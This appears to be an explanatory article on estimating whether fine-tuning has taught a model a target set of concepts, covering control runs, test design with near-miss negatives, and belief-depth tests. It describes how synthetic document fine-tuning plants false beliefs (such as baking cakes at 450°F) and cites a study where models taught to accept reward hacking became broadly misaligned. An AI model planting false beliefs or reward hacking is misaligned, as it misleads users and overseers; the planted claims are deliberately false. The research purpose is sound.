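# Estimating whether a fine-tuned model has acquired a target set of concepts, and how to validate the estimate

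## What it means for a model to have acquired a concept

Fine-tuning continues the training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text, using a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, often to teach the model something. It changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) somewhat and leaves the architecture the same. Suppose a team writes a dataset to teach fifty concepts, such as kinds of faulty argument, with a definition and examples for each, and fine-tunes a model on it. The team then wants to know how many of the fifty concepts the model now has.

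A falling training error doesn't show that a model has acquired the concepts in its fine-tuning documents. The error falls as the model gets better at predicting the documents, whether it is learning the concepts or only the wording. Yet developers rely on this kind of training. Anthropic lists fine-tuning on documents that fit Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how Claude should behave, as one of three steps in aligning its Claude models.

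The starting model is the model just before fine-tuning. The concept dataset is the material written to teach the fifty target concepts. When a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and these vectors are its activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether a concept is present. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept. Researchers can also test whether a direction in the activations affects the model's output by adding a vector in that direction while the model writes and observing how the text changes, which is called steering.

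### The cake example

Much of the evidence on this question comes from experiments that plant a false claim in a model, because the starting model is unlikely to have learned it already. One frequently used claim is that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The method for planting it is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains the model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim holds, including its background and consequences. A language model then proposes kinds of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), generates ideas for individual documents of each kind, writes them, and revises them after a critique. The researchers fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available chat model,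 on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. The web documents are meant to stop the model from bringing up cake in unrelated conversations. In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which uses the same kind of training, a document is about 500 tokens long. At that length, 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens on a single subject.

*Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) lists the false advice planted alongside the oven temperature, including butter straight from the freezer, a quarter cup of vanilla extract and boiling water in the final batter. The paper reuses the models that Slocum and colleagues trained. Reusing models makes results easy to compare, but it also means that several papers can depend on the same few models.

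A bigger problem with applying these results to the fifty concepts is that they come from experiments on isolated facts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) treats a concept as a set of rules for classifying things. "Haiku" is a concept because its rules sort any poem into haiku or not, while Lincoln's year of birth is a fact and doesn't classify anything. The cake claim is closer to Lincoln's year of birth. An experiment with it can show that training changed what a model says and computes, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model has learned a rule it can apply to new cases. Slocum and colleagues list the restriction to isolated facts as a limitation of their work.

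### Five claims that are easy to confuse

When someone says that a model "learned" a concept, they may mean any of these:

- The training run included data about the concept.
- The model can repeat what the data said.
- A researcher can read the concept from the model's activations.
- The concept affects the model's outputs.
- The model applies the concept in new situations.

Each can hold while the next one fails.

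A training log can prove that a document was in the training data, but not that it had a lasting effect on the model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) measured how much better models predict a passage because they trained on it. The effect was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and it depended on the learning rate and on where the passage fell in the training order. So the same cake document could have a lasting effect on one model and almost none on another.

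A model can also repeat a claim without any sign in its activations that it treats the claim as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without any fine-tuning. The model sometimes answered in line with them, nearly always naming the prompt as its source. The researchers also translated the model's activations into the words they pointed towards, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "mistaken". The count averaged 0.534 just after the model had read a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one. The gap could be wider for a concept, because a model can recite a definition by learning only its wording, even if nothing inside the model separates real instances from lookalikes.

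A model's activations can also contain information that does not reach its output. *Inside-Out* (2025) used a model's internal states to score candidate answers to factual questions. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer scored above every wrong candidate, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If we measured knowledge with a probe, we would count those answers as known, even though users would be unlikely to see them.

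Practitioners complain about the last gap, where a concept affects some outputs but isn't applied in new situations. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe models that answer direct questions about the planted material well but act in later tasks as if they had never seen it. In their example, training on documents that say EU regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect when the model is asked to refactor a TypeScript backend, and they suggest adding documents about TypeScript services. A model trained on those documents may pass the test, but the situation is then hardly new to it. Transfer is also a matter of degree. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that political views trained into a model shift its related answers less as the questions move further from the training data, though some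 effect on downstream tasks remains.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) study a case closer to a real concept. They trained models on documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably and judged their own reward-hacking outputs more leniently. When later training taught them to reward hack, they still became broadly misaligned, which the new view should have prevented. Jose and Stastny found SDF predictable when it added a new association and unreliable when it had to override an old one. If a team's fifty concepts include redefinitions of familiar ideas, those will probably be harder to teach.

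The highest of the five claims does not guarantee the ones below it. A model can apply a concept that the fine-tuning data never contained. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes a model that was not fine-tuned on the false claim, only prompted to pretend it was true, and that scored 100% on all four of the belief measures the author was examining. More commonly, the starting model may have already learned the concept from the open web. The model's success in these cases is not evidence of what the fine-tuning did.

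### Acquisition as a difference

Acquisition, then, has to be a difference: a gain in having a concept that the fine-tuning caused, beyond what the starting model had and what any similar training would produce. Write s_c(M) for the score of model M on a test of concept c, for instance the share of test items that it gets right. The cleanest estimate is

acquisition of c = s_c(fine-tuned) − s_c(control)

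The control is the same starting model, fine-tuned in the same way on matched data that lacks the target concepts. The starting model's score, s_c(starting), does not appear because subtracting it from both terms would leave the difference unchanged.

Testing whether a model has acquired a concept requires a control, not just a comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also changes scores on things it never taught. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various entities were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The starting model gave the invented entities an average probability of 0.008 of being real. After SDF on one unrelated false fact, the average was 0.343 across 25 models that had each learned a different fact. A before-and-after comparison using this question would therefore have shown an average gain of 0.335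 for entities that the training never mentioned.

Scores can also fall. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the average truth score of plainly true statements in an 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.90 to 0.83 after training on the cake documents, and to 0.70 after training on documents claiming that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. A detector based on that score would understate what the model had learned.

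The control has to share whatever causes the drift. If the concept dataset consists of confident synthetic articles, articles in the same style about other subjects are a better match than ordinary web text. The number of tokens, learning rate and number of steps should also match. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes three control datasets of differing truthfulness, with 80,000 examples each, which matched the synthetic documents only roughly in token count. Such rough matching is typical in practice and better than none. Even with a perfect match, training runs vary by chance, so a small difference between one fine-tuned model and one control may mean very little. Training several of each averages out this variation, but as Lesci and colleagues point out about memorisation, the result then describes the training procedure rather than the particular model of interest.

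Often nobody has trained a control. The fallback is to take concepts that are absent from the data and treat their average gain as the gain that any similar training would produce:

acquisition of c ≈ [s_c(fine-tuned) − s_c(starting)] − mean over absent concepts u of [s_u(fine-tuned) − s_u(starting)]

Suppose the score on a target concept rises from 0.22 to 0.71, while the average over untrained concepts rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The raw gain on the target is 0.49, and the untrained concepts gained 0.15. The adjusted gain is therefore 0.49 − 0.15 = 0.34. Nearly a third of the raw gain would have occurred without training on the target concept.

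Economists call this a difference-in-differences, and Lesci and colleagues set out its assumptions when they apply it to memorised text. The main one is parallel trends, meaning that without the teaching, target and untrained concepts would on average have changed by the same amount. This can fail with concepts. If the untrained concepts had started at 0.90, they could have gained at most 0.10, and the estimate for the same target would have been at least 0.39. If training on sunk costs also improves the model's grasp of a related fallacy on the untrained list, the subtraction removes real learning. It helps to choose untrained concepts that have starting scores similar to the targets' and are not closely related to them.

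Lesci and colleagues estimate only average effects for groups of passages, because the effect on a single passage depends on too many unobserved factors. Similarly, an adjusted gain of 0.34 is fairly reliable as an average over fifty target concepts, but much less reliable as an estimate for one concept.

The team first asked how many of the fifty concepts the model has, which depends only on its scores after training. How many it acquired also depends on its scores before training. If the starting model scored 0.95 on a concept and the fine-tuned model scores 0.96, the fine-tuned model has the concept but acquired next to nothing. A model that already had thirty of the fifty before training could make a useless dataset look good.

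### What each level of access allows

How much of this anyone can carry out depends on what they can get hold of.

| Access | What it makes possible | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the fine-tuned model | Direct questions, and new tasks that call for the concept | The starting score, and everything about activations |
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | The same, plus probes and steering | Whether the starting model would give the same results |
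| Weights of both models | Gains on every kind of score, the adjusted gain, and a comparison of activations | Which test items merely repeat the training text |
| Both models and the training data | Test items that the model has not seen, and a matched control fine-tune | Luck in the training run, unless someone trains several models |

A team that did its own fine-tuning normally has all of this and is limited mainly by the cost of extra training runs. An outside auditor may have only the outputs. If the starting model is public, the auditor can ask it the same questions and calculate the gains.

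If it isn't, a team can still make a cruder comparison by subtracting the fine-tuned model's score on untrained concepts from its score on target concepts. In the example, that gives 0.71 − 0.35 = 0.36, and the extra 0.02 is the target concepts' lead over the untrained ones before fine-tuning. For memorised text, Lesci and colleagues show that such a comparison is unbiased when the training items are chosen at random. A team could easily arrange this by writing a hundred concepts and randomly choosing fifty to teach.

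### Behaviour or representation

All of these formulas leave open what the score s_c should measure, and here researchers hold two views of what having a concept is.

On the behavioural view, a model has a concept if it shows the right pattern of behaviour. Sutradhar and Roger take this view of facts. When they say a model "believes" something, they mean that it behaves as if it did. The view is attractive because behaviour is what users encounter, and anyone with access to the outputs can test it. But every test is finite, and Mancoridis and colleagues explain precisely why this is a problem. Let an interpretation of a concept be a function f that marks each relevant string as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. Exams work on people because people misunderstand in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's syllable pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku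 wrong in the same way. A short list of questions can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding, so a person who answers them all correctly must have the interpretation f*. A model may misunderstand in ways that no person does, so its interpretation can match f* on the whole list and differ from it on other strings.

The test covered seven models of the time, including GPT-4o, and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an instance and about 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They did better at deciding whether an example was an instance, with an error rate of roughly 27%, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may well do better, but a correct definition still isn't enough to show that a model can use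 a concept correctly.

On the representational view, a model has a concept if it represents that concept internally. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey, describes a concept as a human-understandable account of a pattern that a model has learned to represent. This criterion is too weak alone, as shown by the answers that models represented internally but never produced in 1,000 attempts. A stronger version also requires the representation to appear when instances of the concept appear, and to drive the outputs that the concept should drive. This would detect a model that merely goes along with its prompt, but it requires access to the weights and introduces its own errors. Slocum and colleagues, who combine behavioral and representational evidence into a measure of belief depth, found that probes could distinguish most planted falsehoods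 from true statements. They do not conclude that the model disbelieves the falsehoods, because the probe may have been responding to quirks of the synthetic documents, which contain more words of surprise than normal text.

The two views mostly agree on easy cases but disagree on others. For example, another of that study's models was trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to critique a text. A behavioural score therefore depends on which task the tester chose, and an internal score depends on whether the probe reads the activations during the problem or during the critique. Either kind of score can go into the formulas, so a team that reports an acquisition of 0.34 also has to say what it measured.

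## Turning a concept dataset into a test

The score s_c depends on the test items, and a careless set of items can give a high score to a model that has learned only a concept's vocabulary. One such concept is the sunk cost fallacy, a faulty argument that the team might want to teach. People commit it when they continue with something because of what they have already put into it and can't get back.

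### From a name to test items

A concept's name doesn't settle which texts count as examples of it. A company that finishes a half-built bridge because half a bridge is worthless may be reasoning well, not committing the sunk cost fallacy, if the remaining work costs less than the finished bridge is worth. The team therefore needs a written definition, and its first draft will probably miss something. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve a draft. The researchers asked a language model for examples with and without a concept, without showing it their definition. Each researcher labelled the examples alone, using both the draft and their own intuition, and the group then looked for features that had guided their labels but were missing from the draft. After two or three rounds, their definition of ambition required a character to want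 a goal, higher status or result "through their efforts, skill, or courage", which excludes hoping to win the lottery.

For sunk costs, the definition might say that a text is an instance if someone in it gives money, time or effort that is already gone as a reason to continue. The team can then write items:

| Test item | Type |
|---|---|
| "We've spent four years on this merger, so we can't walk away now." | Positive |
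| "The show is dreadful now, but I've watched two seasons, so I'll finish it." | Positive without any words about spending |
| "The bakery opens at seven on Sundays." | Random negative |
| "I've already paid for my ticket, so I can go straight in." | Near-miss: the past payment is a good reason |
| "Cancelling would cost us a $2 million penalty, so let's finish." | Near-miss: the cost is still to come |
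| "I've lost six hands in a row, so I'm due a win." | Near-miss: a different fallacy |

A near-miss negative resembles the concept on the surface but isn't an instance of it. Most papers call it a hard negative.

Suppose the test has 50 positives and 50 random negatives, and we classify its items with a keyword rule that marks a text as a sunk cost argument if it contains "already", "spent", "paid" or "lost". If 45 of the positives and 2 of the random negatives contain one of these words, the rule gets 45 + 48 = 93 items out of 100 right. Now replace the random negatives with 50 near-misses, 44 of which contain one of the words. The rule gets 45 + 6 = 51 right, about as good as guessing.

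Fine-tuning makes this worse. After training on thousands of documents about sunk costs, a model may start to label any text that mentions past spending as an example of the fallacy. If the test uses only random negatives, this habit looks like acquisition, because the model identifies more positives and makes hardly any new mistakes. Subtracting the score of a control fine-tune doesn't correct for this, since training on other subjects wouldn't create the habit, so only near-misses can expose it.

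Image researchers ran into the same problem. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) traces the usual recipe to a method called foiling, which takes a correct caption for a picture and changes one controlled aspect of it. In some of the benchmarks that followed, a model could spot certain negatives from the caption alone, and a later benchmark had to remove them. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), classifiers trained on a vision model's activations did significantly worse on images that lacked the usual background, such as a horse without a pasture, and a text classifier could rely on the words "already spent" in the same way.

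A text that looks like a near-miss may turn out to be a real instance. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026), which tests search systems on scientific papers, handles this by pooling papers that look relevant to a research problem, judging every one, and keeping as negatives only those that can't be used to solve the problem. Our team could do the same with business news and advice columns that mention past spending, checking each paragraph against the definition.

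Another mistake is to use examples of a concept's opposite as examples of its absence. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), human raters checked pairs of passages written to have or lack a concept. For moral valence (how morally good or bad something is), only 45% of individual ratings were "valid", and none of the ten pairs met the threshold of two raters calling it clean. The negatives were morally bad when they should have been neutral. For causation and deception, about 63% of ratings were valid. A probe separates opposites perfectly, so high accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake. For sunk costs, an opposite example would have someone say to forget the four years and walk away. The test should include a few such items, but if all the negatives were like that, a model could pass by detecting whether the speaker wants to continue or quit.

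### Keeping the training data out

A search for shared phrases will find test items that copy the concept dataset's wording, but items that repeat its situations are harder to catch. If 400 training documents have a manager refusing to cancel a software project, a test item about another manager and another project is barely new. A safer method is to assign each scenario, template (a sentence frame with slots to fill) and source entirely to training or entirely to the test before writing anything.

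Leakage can also come from the process that generates the items. Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote all their examples with one language model and one prompt, and they warn that their test accuracy may overstate how well their classifiers would do on truly unseen text. A team that generated its concept dataset with one model would do better to have people, or at least a different model, write the test. The same problem affects negatives. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) makes hard negatives for both training and testing by applying the same five rules to a definition, such as replacing "the capital city of France" with a description of a technology company. Its test therefore checks whether a model can make the kinds of distinction it was trained on. If the team's dataset includes the ticket example as a contrast, the test needs near-misses of other kinds.

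### Matched pairs from book templates

Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to remove giveaways by building positives and negatives in pairs. They took passages of one to three consecutive sentences from English books on Project Gutenberg and kept 30,000 passages about people as templates. For each template, a language model wrote one text with the concept and one without it, both imitating the template's structure. One template was a line in which Miss Anstice wants the girls to understand something. For ambition, the model turned it into "I aim to reach a million followers this year" as the positive and "I need the followers to see this" as the negative. The setting changed every five examples, from workplaces to sports to social media.

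A separately prompted model then relabelled everything, and the researchers kept a pair only if its two labels differed. They also searched for stems such as "ambit" and "aspir" to remove any pair that contained the concept's name or a close synonym. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples for each of four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy.

The pairs match much better in sentence structure than in subject. In one pair, the positive example describes a woman working day and night on innovative apps, and the negative describes a woman sorting family albums. A classifier that associates start-ups with ambition would label both correctly. Two of the paper's five sample positives for democracy contain the phrase "civic engagement", which the stem filter doesn't catch. The paper's measurements suggest that such clues from subject and vocabulary are common. A simple classifier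 detected ambition with 87% accuracy after the researchers averaged Llama-3-8B's token vectors, which discards word order, before any layer had processed them in context.

Some of that 87% is legitimate, because people use different words when they write about ambition. But when word averages do this well on a test, a model's high score is weak evidence that it has learned anything beyond the words. A team can run this check on its own items before it tests any model. If a classifier that only counts words can separate positives from negatives, the test needs better near-misses.

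### The Concept10 items

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole process for hundreds of concepts. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives by answering ordinary instructions with text that incorporated the concept. The random negatives were plain answers from the model under study, reused across concepts to save money. To make hard negatives, GPT-4o-mini listed phrases related to the concept, picked out words with several meanings, and wrote texts that used those words in an unrelated sense.

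Hard negatives that share only keywords with the concept defeat a keyword search, but they are a weak test of a concept like sunk costs. One might be a paragraph about a sunken ship, which a model can classify correctly by distinguishing ships from budgets, without having learned what the fallacy is.

A different model wrote the random negatives, so a classifier could separate many of them from the positives by style alone. Wu and colleagues included a word-counting classifier as a baseline, noting that it exploits statistical biases in generated text. Its average AUC was 0.914, against 0.942 for the best method that uses activations. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5.

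*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) uses ten of these concepts, in a set called Concept10. Each concept has 36 positives, 36 random negatives and between 2 and 8 hard negatives. One concept is references to JSON objects (a common data format) in programming, and its hard negatives include code that manipulates data structures but never mentions JSON. The paper compares several ways of detecting a concept from activations, including its own method, HARP, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Against all negatives, HARP scored 0.892 and the oracle 0.877. Against hard negatives alone, HARP fell to 0.856 and the oracle to 0.756.

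The headline score barely reflects this difference because only 48 of the set's 768 items are hard negatives, about 12% of all negatives. A detector that was perfect on random negatives and no better than guessing on hard ones would score about 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94, higher than either method. So a team should report results on hard negatives separately and write more than a handful of them. With only two for a concept, one badly written item can move that concept's score on them by half.

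Concept10 also provides little evidence about abstract concepts. Its concepts come from automatic descriptions of individual directions in a model's activations, and Wu and colleagues note that these descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss high-level abstractions.

### FICO and invented names

We can't tell from any of these items whether a model learned a concept during fine-tuning or before it. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* by inventing names. Their dataset, FICO, starts from 500 concrete concepts such as dog and 500 abstract ones such as love. For each concept, they took relations such as "a dog is capable of running" from ConceptNet, a large public graph of common knowledge. They replaced the concept's name with a fictional one and turned each relation into sentences,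 using one set of templates for training and a separate set for the test. If the new name for dog were "blenk", the model might be trained on "a blenk has the ability to run" and tested on completing "one thing a blenk can do is".

The main experiment trained GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, first on FICO and then on a dataset of biographies that has nothing to do with the concepts. Three newer models, with one to eight billion parameters, served as checks. The measure is the target's logit, the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts all the scores into probabilities:

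learning degree = logit after FICO − logit before FICO

forgetting degree = logit after FICO − logit after the biographies

A concept's degree is the average over its facts. Across the 500 tested concepts, the distributions of both degrees had a single peak and a wide spread. The same training taught some concepts much better than others, so a model can have a good average over fifty concepts and still have barely learned several of them.

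Concepts with a larger learning degree also tended to have a larger forgetting degree. Yao and colleagues see a trade-off between how strongly a model acquires a concept and how stable the concept is afterwards. They may be right, but the two degrees would correlate somewhat anyway, because both are differences that include the logit after FICO. If the three logits were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the two degrees would still correlate at 0.5. The share of the gain that survives later training would be a fairer measure. Either way, a team that plans further training should repeat its test afterwards.

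The researchers also looked for signs of learning inside the model. They ranked its internal connections by their importance for a concept's facts and kept enough of the top ones for the reduced network to retain at least 70% of the full model's performance on that concept. They call this reduced network the concept's circuit. Several measures of the circuit's shape correlated with learning degree. On GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.447 for density, the share of possible connections that are present. Correlations were similar for k-core, the depth of the densely connected core, and for the unevenness of centrality, which is high when a few nodes dominate. The correlation was 0.409 for global efficiency, which is high when paths through the circuit are short. For random graphs, all the correlations were below 0.08 in absolute value.

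These are rank correlations, and squaring 0.447 gives 0.20, so density accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how concepts rank on learning, and for less in the other models. The relationship is real but much too weak to determine whether a model learned a particular concept.

| Model | Density and learning (correlation) | Centrality and learning (correlation) | Target probability, trained with most related concepts | Target probability, trained with least related concepts |
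|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.447 | 0.440 | 0.575 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.399 | 0.163 | 0.754 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.349 | 0.148 | 0.781 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.807 | 0.881 |

The last two columns matter more for our team. Yao and colleagues trained each concept alongside the 100 concepts most similar to it, 100 moderately similar ones, or the 100 least similar. In all four models, a concept was harder to learn when trained alongside similar ones, even when the concepts had no words in common. The circuits of similar concepts also overlapped more, which may be the cause. Fifty kinds of faulty argument are very similar to one another, so the best near-misses for one fallacy may be positive examples of the others, which test whether the model has mixed them up.

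Circuits also changed in stages. In GPT-2 Large, the shape measures rose steeply during the first one and a half passes through the data and levelled off after about five. During training on the biographies, they rose briefly and then declined. In a repeat of both rounds of training, the correlation with learning reached 0.512.

They then used density to decide which old material to rehearse. After GPT-2 Large had learned a set of recent real-world facts and was then trained on the biographies, its accuracy on the facts was 1.93%. Mixing in a random 1% of the old material raised this to 11.76%, and choosing the concepts with the densest circuits instead raised it to 22.49%. With half of the old material mixed in, the advantage of choosing by density shrank to 4 percentage points (86.48% against 82.48%).

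### Could the model have learned only the answer format?

A target's logit can rise without the model learning anything about blenks. Training on thousands of FICO sentences will raise the logits of short verbs after "has the ability to", especially verbs that are common in the dataset. The logit of "run" would then rise for any invented name. Logits can also all rise by the same amount without changing any probability. Yao and colleagues also report log-probabilities, which fixes this second problem but not the first.

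The models must have learned a good deal about which answers go with which names, not just the format. If learning the format only made fifty verbs equally likely, each would get a probability of 0.02, but the targets in the table average between 0.575 and 0.889. Learning the format could still account for part of each concept's rise, and perhaps for some of the differences between concepts, since some targets are more typical of the dataset than others.

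One control needs no extra training. The researcher puts a name that the model never saw into the same template and subtracts the rise in the logit of "run" after that name. This removes the effect of the template and of common answers, but not the effect of having seen the name. A better control is to fine-tune the starting model on the same names, templates and answers, but with the answers shuffled among the concepts. That model can learn the format, the names and the set of answers, but not which answer belongs to blenk. If the logit of "run" rises by 9 after normal training and by 6 after shuffled training, only the difference of 3 reflects knowledge of the concept.

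The same doubt applies to the paper's finding that training first on one type of knowledge often helped with another. For example, later learning of synonyms and opposites improved by 63.74% when the model had first learned what kind of thing each concept is. The comparison model had first trained on the biographies for the same number of steps, so it had seen neither the invented names nor FICO's short sentences. Some of the benefit may come from familiarity with those.

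Even with a perfect control, FICO measures something narrower than having a concept. The test restates the training facts in new words. Of the five claims, it can show that a model repeats what the data said and that the model doesn't depend on the exact wording. It can't show that the model could recognise a blenk in a story. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover broader abstraction or combining concepts.

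The invented names may also change what the model has to learn. A model that reads that blenks bark and have four legs might conclude that "blenk" means dog and fill in the rest from what it already knows about dogs. Learning a synonym this way is probably easier than learning a new category. Real fine-tuning often has to sharpen or correct a concept the model already has some idea of, such as sunk costs, which Jose and Stastny's results suggest is harder.

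### Concepts with disputed boundaries

Every construction so far assumes that each item has a right label. For envy and ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues had four people label several hundred examples and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for both concepts, which is good but still reflects considerable disagreement. They then dropped the examples without a confident label, 37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy, and used the rest to check the model that relabels the dataset. The model agreed with people on 98% and 93% of these. It would presumably have done worse on the dropped examples, and the full dataset contains many like them.

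Only one person labelled the examples for democracy, so there is no measure of agreement for probably the most contested of the four concepts. In one example labelled positive, a woman suggests that "perhaps the online community could decide". The written definition calls democracy a system of governance with equal rights and the rule of law, and two careful annotators could easily disagree about whether an online poll qualifies.

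Dropping disputed items makes a test cleaner, but for normative concepts it can remove the most useful ones. Suppose a concept dataset defines fairness as treating everyone identically. The starting model already labels a bribed judge unfair, so items like this leave little room for improvement. Items in which identical treatment leaves some people much worse off can show a larger gain, because the dataset's definition and other common ideas of fairness lead to different answers. Annotators will disagree about these items, but the team can keep them and label each with both the answer that follows from the dataset's definition and the answer most annotators give. If the fine-tuned model moves towards the dataset's answers and a control fine-tune doesn't, the fine-tuned model has acquired the version of fairness the team set out to teach.

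## Testing what the model says and does

Before scoring the model on test items, the team has to choose a task. The team can ask the model to define the sunk cost fallacy, to label an argument that commits it, or to advise a manager whose project is failing, with no mention of the fallacy in the prompt. The closer the task is to the training documents, the more ways a model can pass it without having the concept.

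### Ordering the tests by distance from the training text

| Test | Example for sunk costs | What a pass helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of held-out statements | Compare the model's probabilities for a correct and an incorrect new sentence | The model only memorised the training sentences |
| Recall | "What is the sunk cost fallacy?" | It recognises a correct statement but can't produce one |
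| Paraphrase | "Why can 'we've already paid for it' be a bad reason?" | It depends on a familiar wording |
| Classification of new cases | Label the four-year merger and the $2 million penalty | It can only recite a definition |
| Use in a task that never names the concept | Advise a company on a half-built warehouse | It applies the concept only when someone mentions it |
| Resistance to challenge | Tell the model that its correct label is wrong | It is going along with whatever the prompt suggests |

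The likelihood test doesn't need the model to write anything. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the log-probability of a sentence is the sum over its tokens:

log p(sentence) = Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Training on articles about sunk costs raises the log-probability of almost any sentence in the same style, including false ones. A better test compares two sentences that differ in a single word, such as "a sunk cost is money you can't get back" and the same sentence with "can". Suppose the correct version's natural-log probability is higher by 0.4 in the control fine-tune and by 2.0 in the model trained on the articles. The odds in its favour are then about 1.5 to 1 in the control and 7.4 to 1 in the trained model, and a general increase in probability for that style can't explain the difference. But the model may still have learned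 only that "sunk" goes with "can't get back".

Recall and paraphrase are harder because the model has to produce the answer, but both are still direct questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents fixed and varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. In the least varied case, the documents were all paraphrases of one description. Variety made little difference to the models' answers to direct questions, but a large difference when the models had to use the fact in a task or reason from it. Two models can therefore look the same on recall and paraphrase even when one has learned far more than the other.

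Classification uses the positives and near-misses the team has already written. It is the first test in the table that requires a rule for sorting cases, but the prompt still identifies the concept to look for. The team can remove that hint by writing a task where the concept changes the right answer but never appears in the question.

Suppose a company has spent $5 million on a warehouse. Finishing it will cost another $3 million, and the finished building will be worth $4 million, so the company should finish. In a second version, the company has already spent $50 million, and it should still finish. In a third, finishing will cost $6 million, and the company should stop. A model that uses the sunk-cost concept should change its advice when the remaining cost changes and keep it when the past spending changes. The score depends on the decision, so the model gets no credit for using the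 right vocabulary. Spotting a fallacy in someone else's argument and avoiding it in one's own advice are different skills, and the concept dataset may teach only the first. The starting model may also get the arithmetic right already, so the comparison with a control is still necessary.

### Belief depth

The most thorough use of the harder tests is for planted facts. Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how far a planted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. It has three parts: generality (whether the model uses the claim in related contexts), robustness (whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument) and whether the model represents the claim internally as it represents true statements, which they measured with probes. They planted 24 false facts, in four grades of plausibility:

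| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
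| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared three ways of planting each fact in Llama 3.3 70B: prompting, mechanistic editing and SDF. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on a separate test. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which directly rewrites the weights that link a subject to an object, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes.

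Three tests measured generality. In downstream tasks, the model did a job to which the false fact was relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven. Questions about causal implications covered a direct consequence of the fact, such as safety rules about temperature in commercial bakeries. In Fermi estimates (rough calculations from a chain of guesses), the model estimated a quantity that would differ if the fact were true. For instance, a bakery's equipment maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the truth better.

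SDF models used the planted facts in most of these tests, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. Some planted facts even affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. Mechanistic editing did badly throughout, perhaps partly because AlphaEdit works on short links between a subject and an object, so the researchers had to cut a description of several paragraphs into single sentences to use it.

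Prompted models did about as well as SDF models on generality. A prompted model has the same weights as the starting model, so it has learned nothing, but it still writes oven code with the wrong temperature and carries the error into its estimates. So when a model applies a claim several steps away from its source, that is good evidence that it can reason with the claim but weak evidence that it has accepted it.

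### Under challenge

The two methods came apart in the robustness tests. The researchers first asked open questions about each fact with no pressure at all, to get a level for comparison. Then they applied pressure in different ways:

- A system prompt told the model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught".
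- The model had to find what was false in a text that agreed with the planted fact.
- Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

The system prompt lowered the SDF models' scores only slightly but the prompted models' scores substantially. In the debates, prompted models often gave up the claim, while SDF models mostly kept it, and some SDF models tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the training documents. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that a fact was true. It scored well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. This is useful because pretending is the hardest of the simpler explanations to rule out with ordinary questions.

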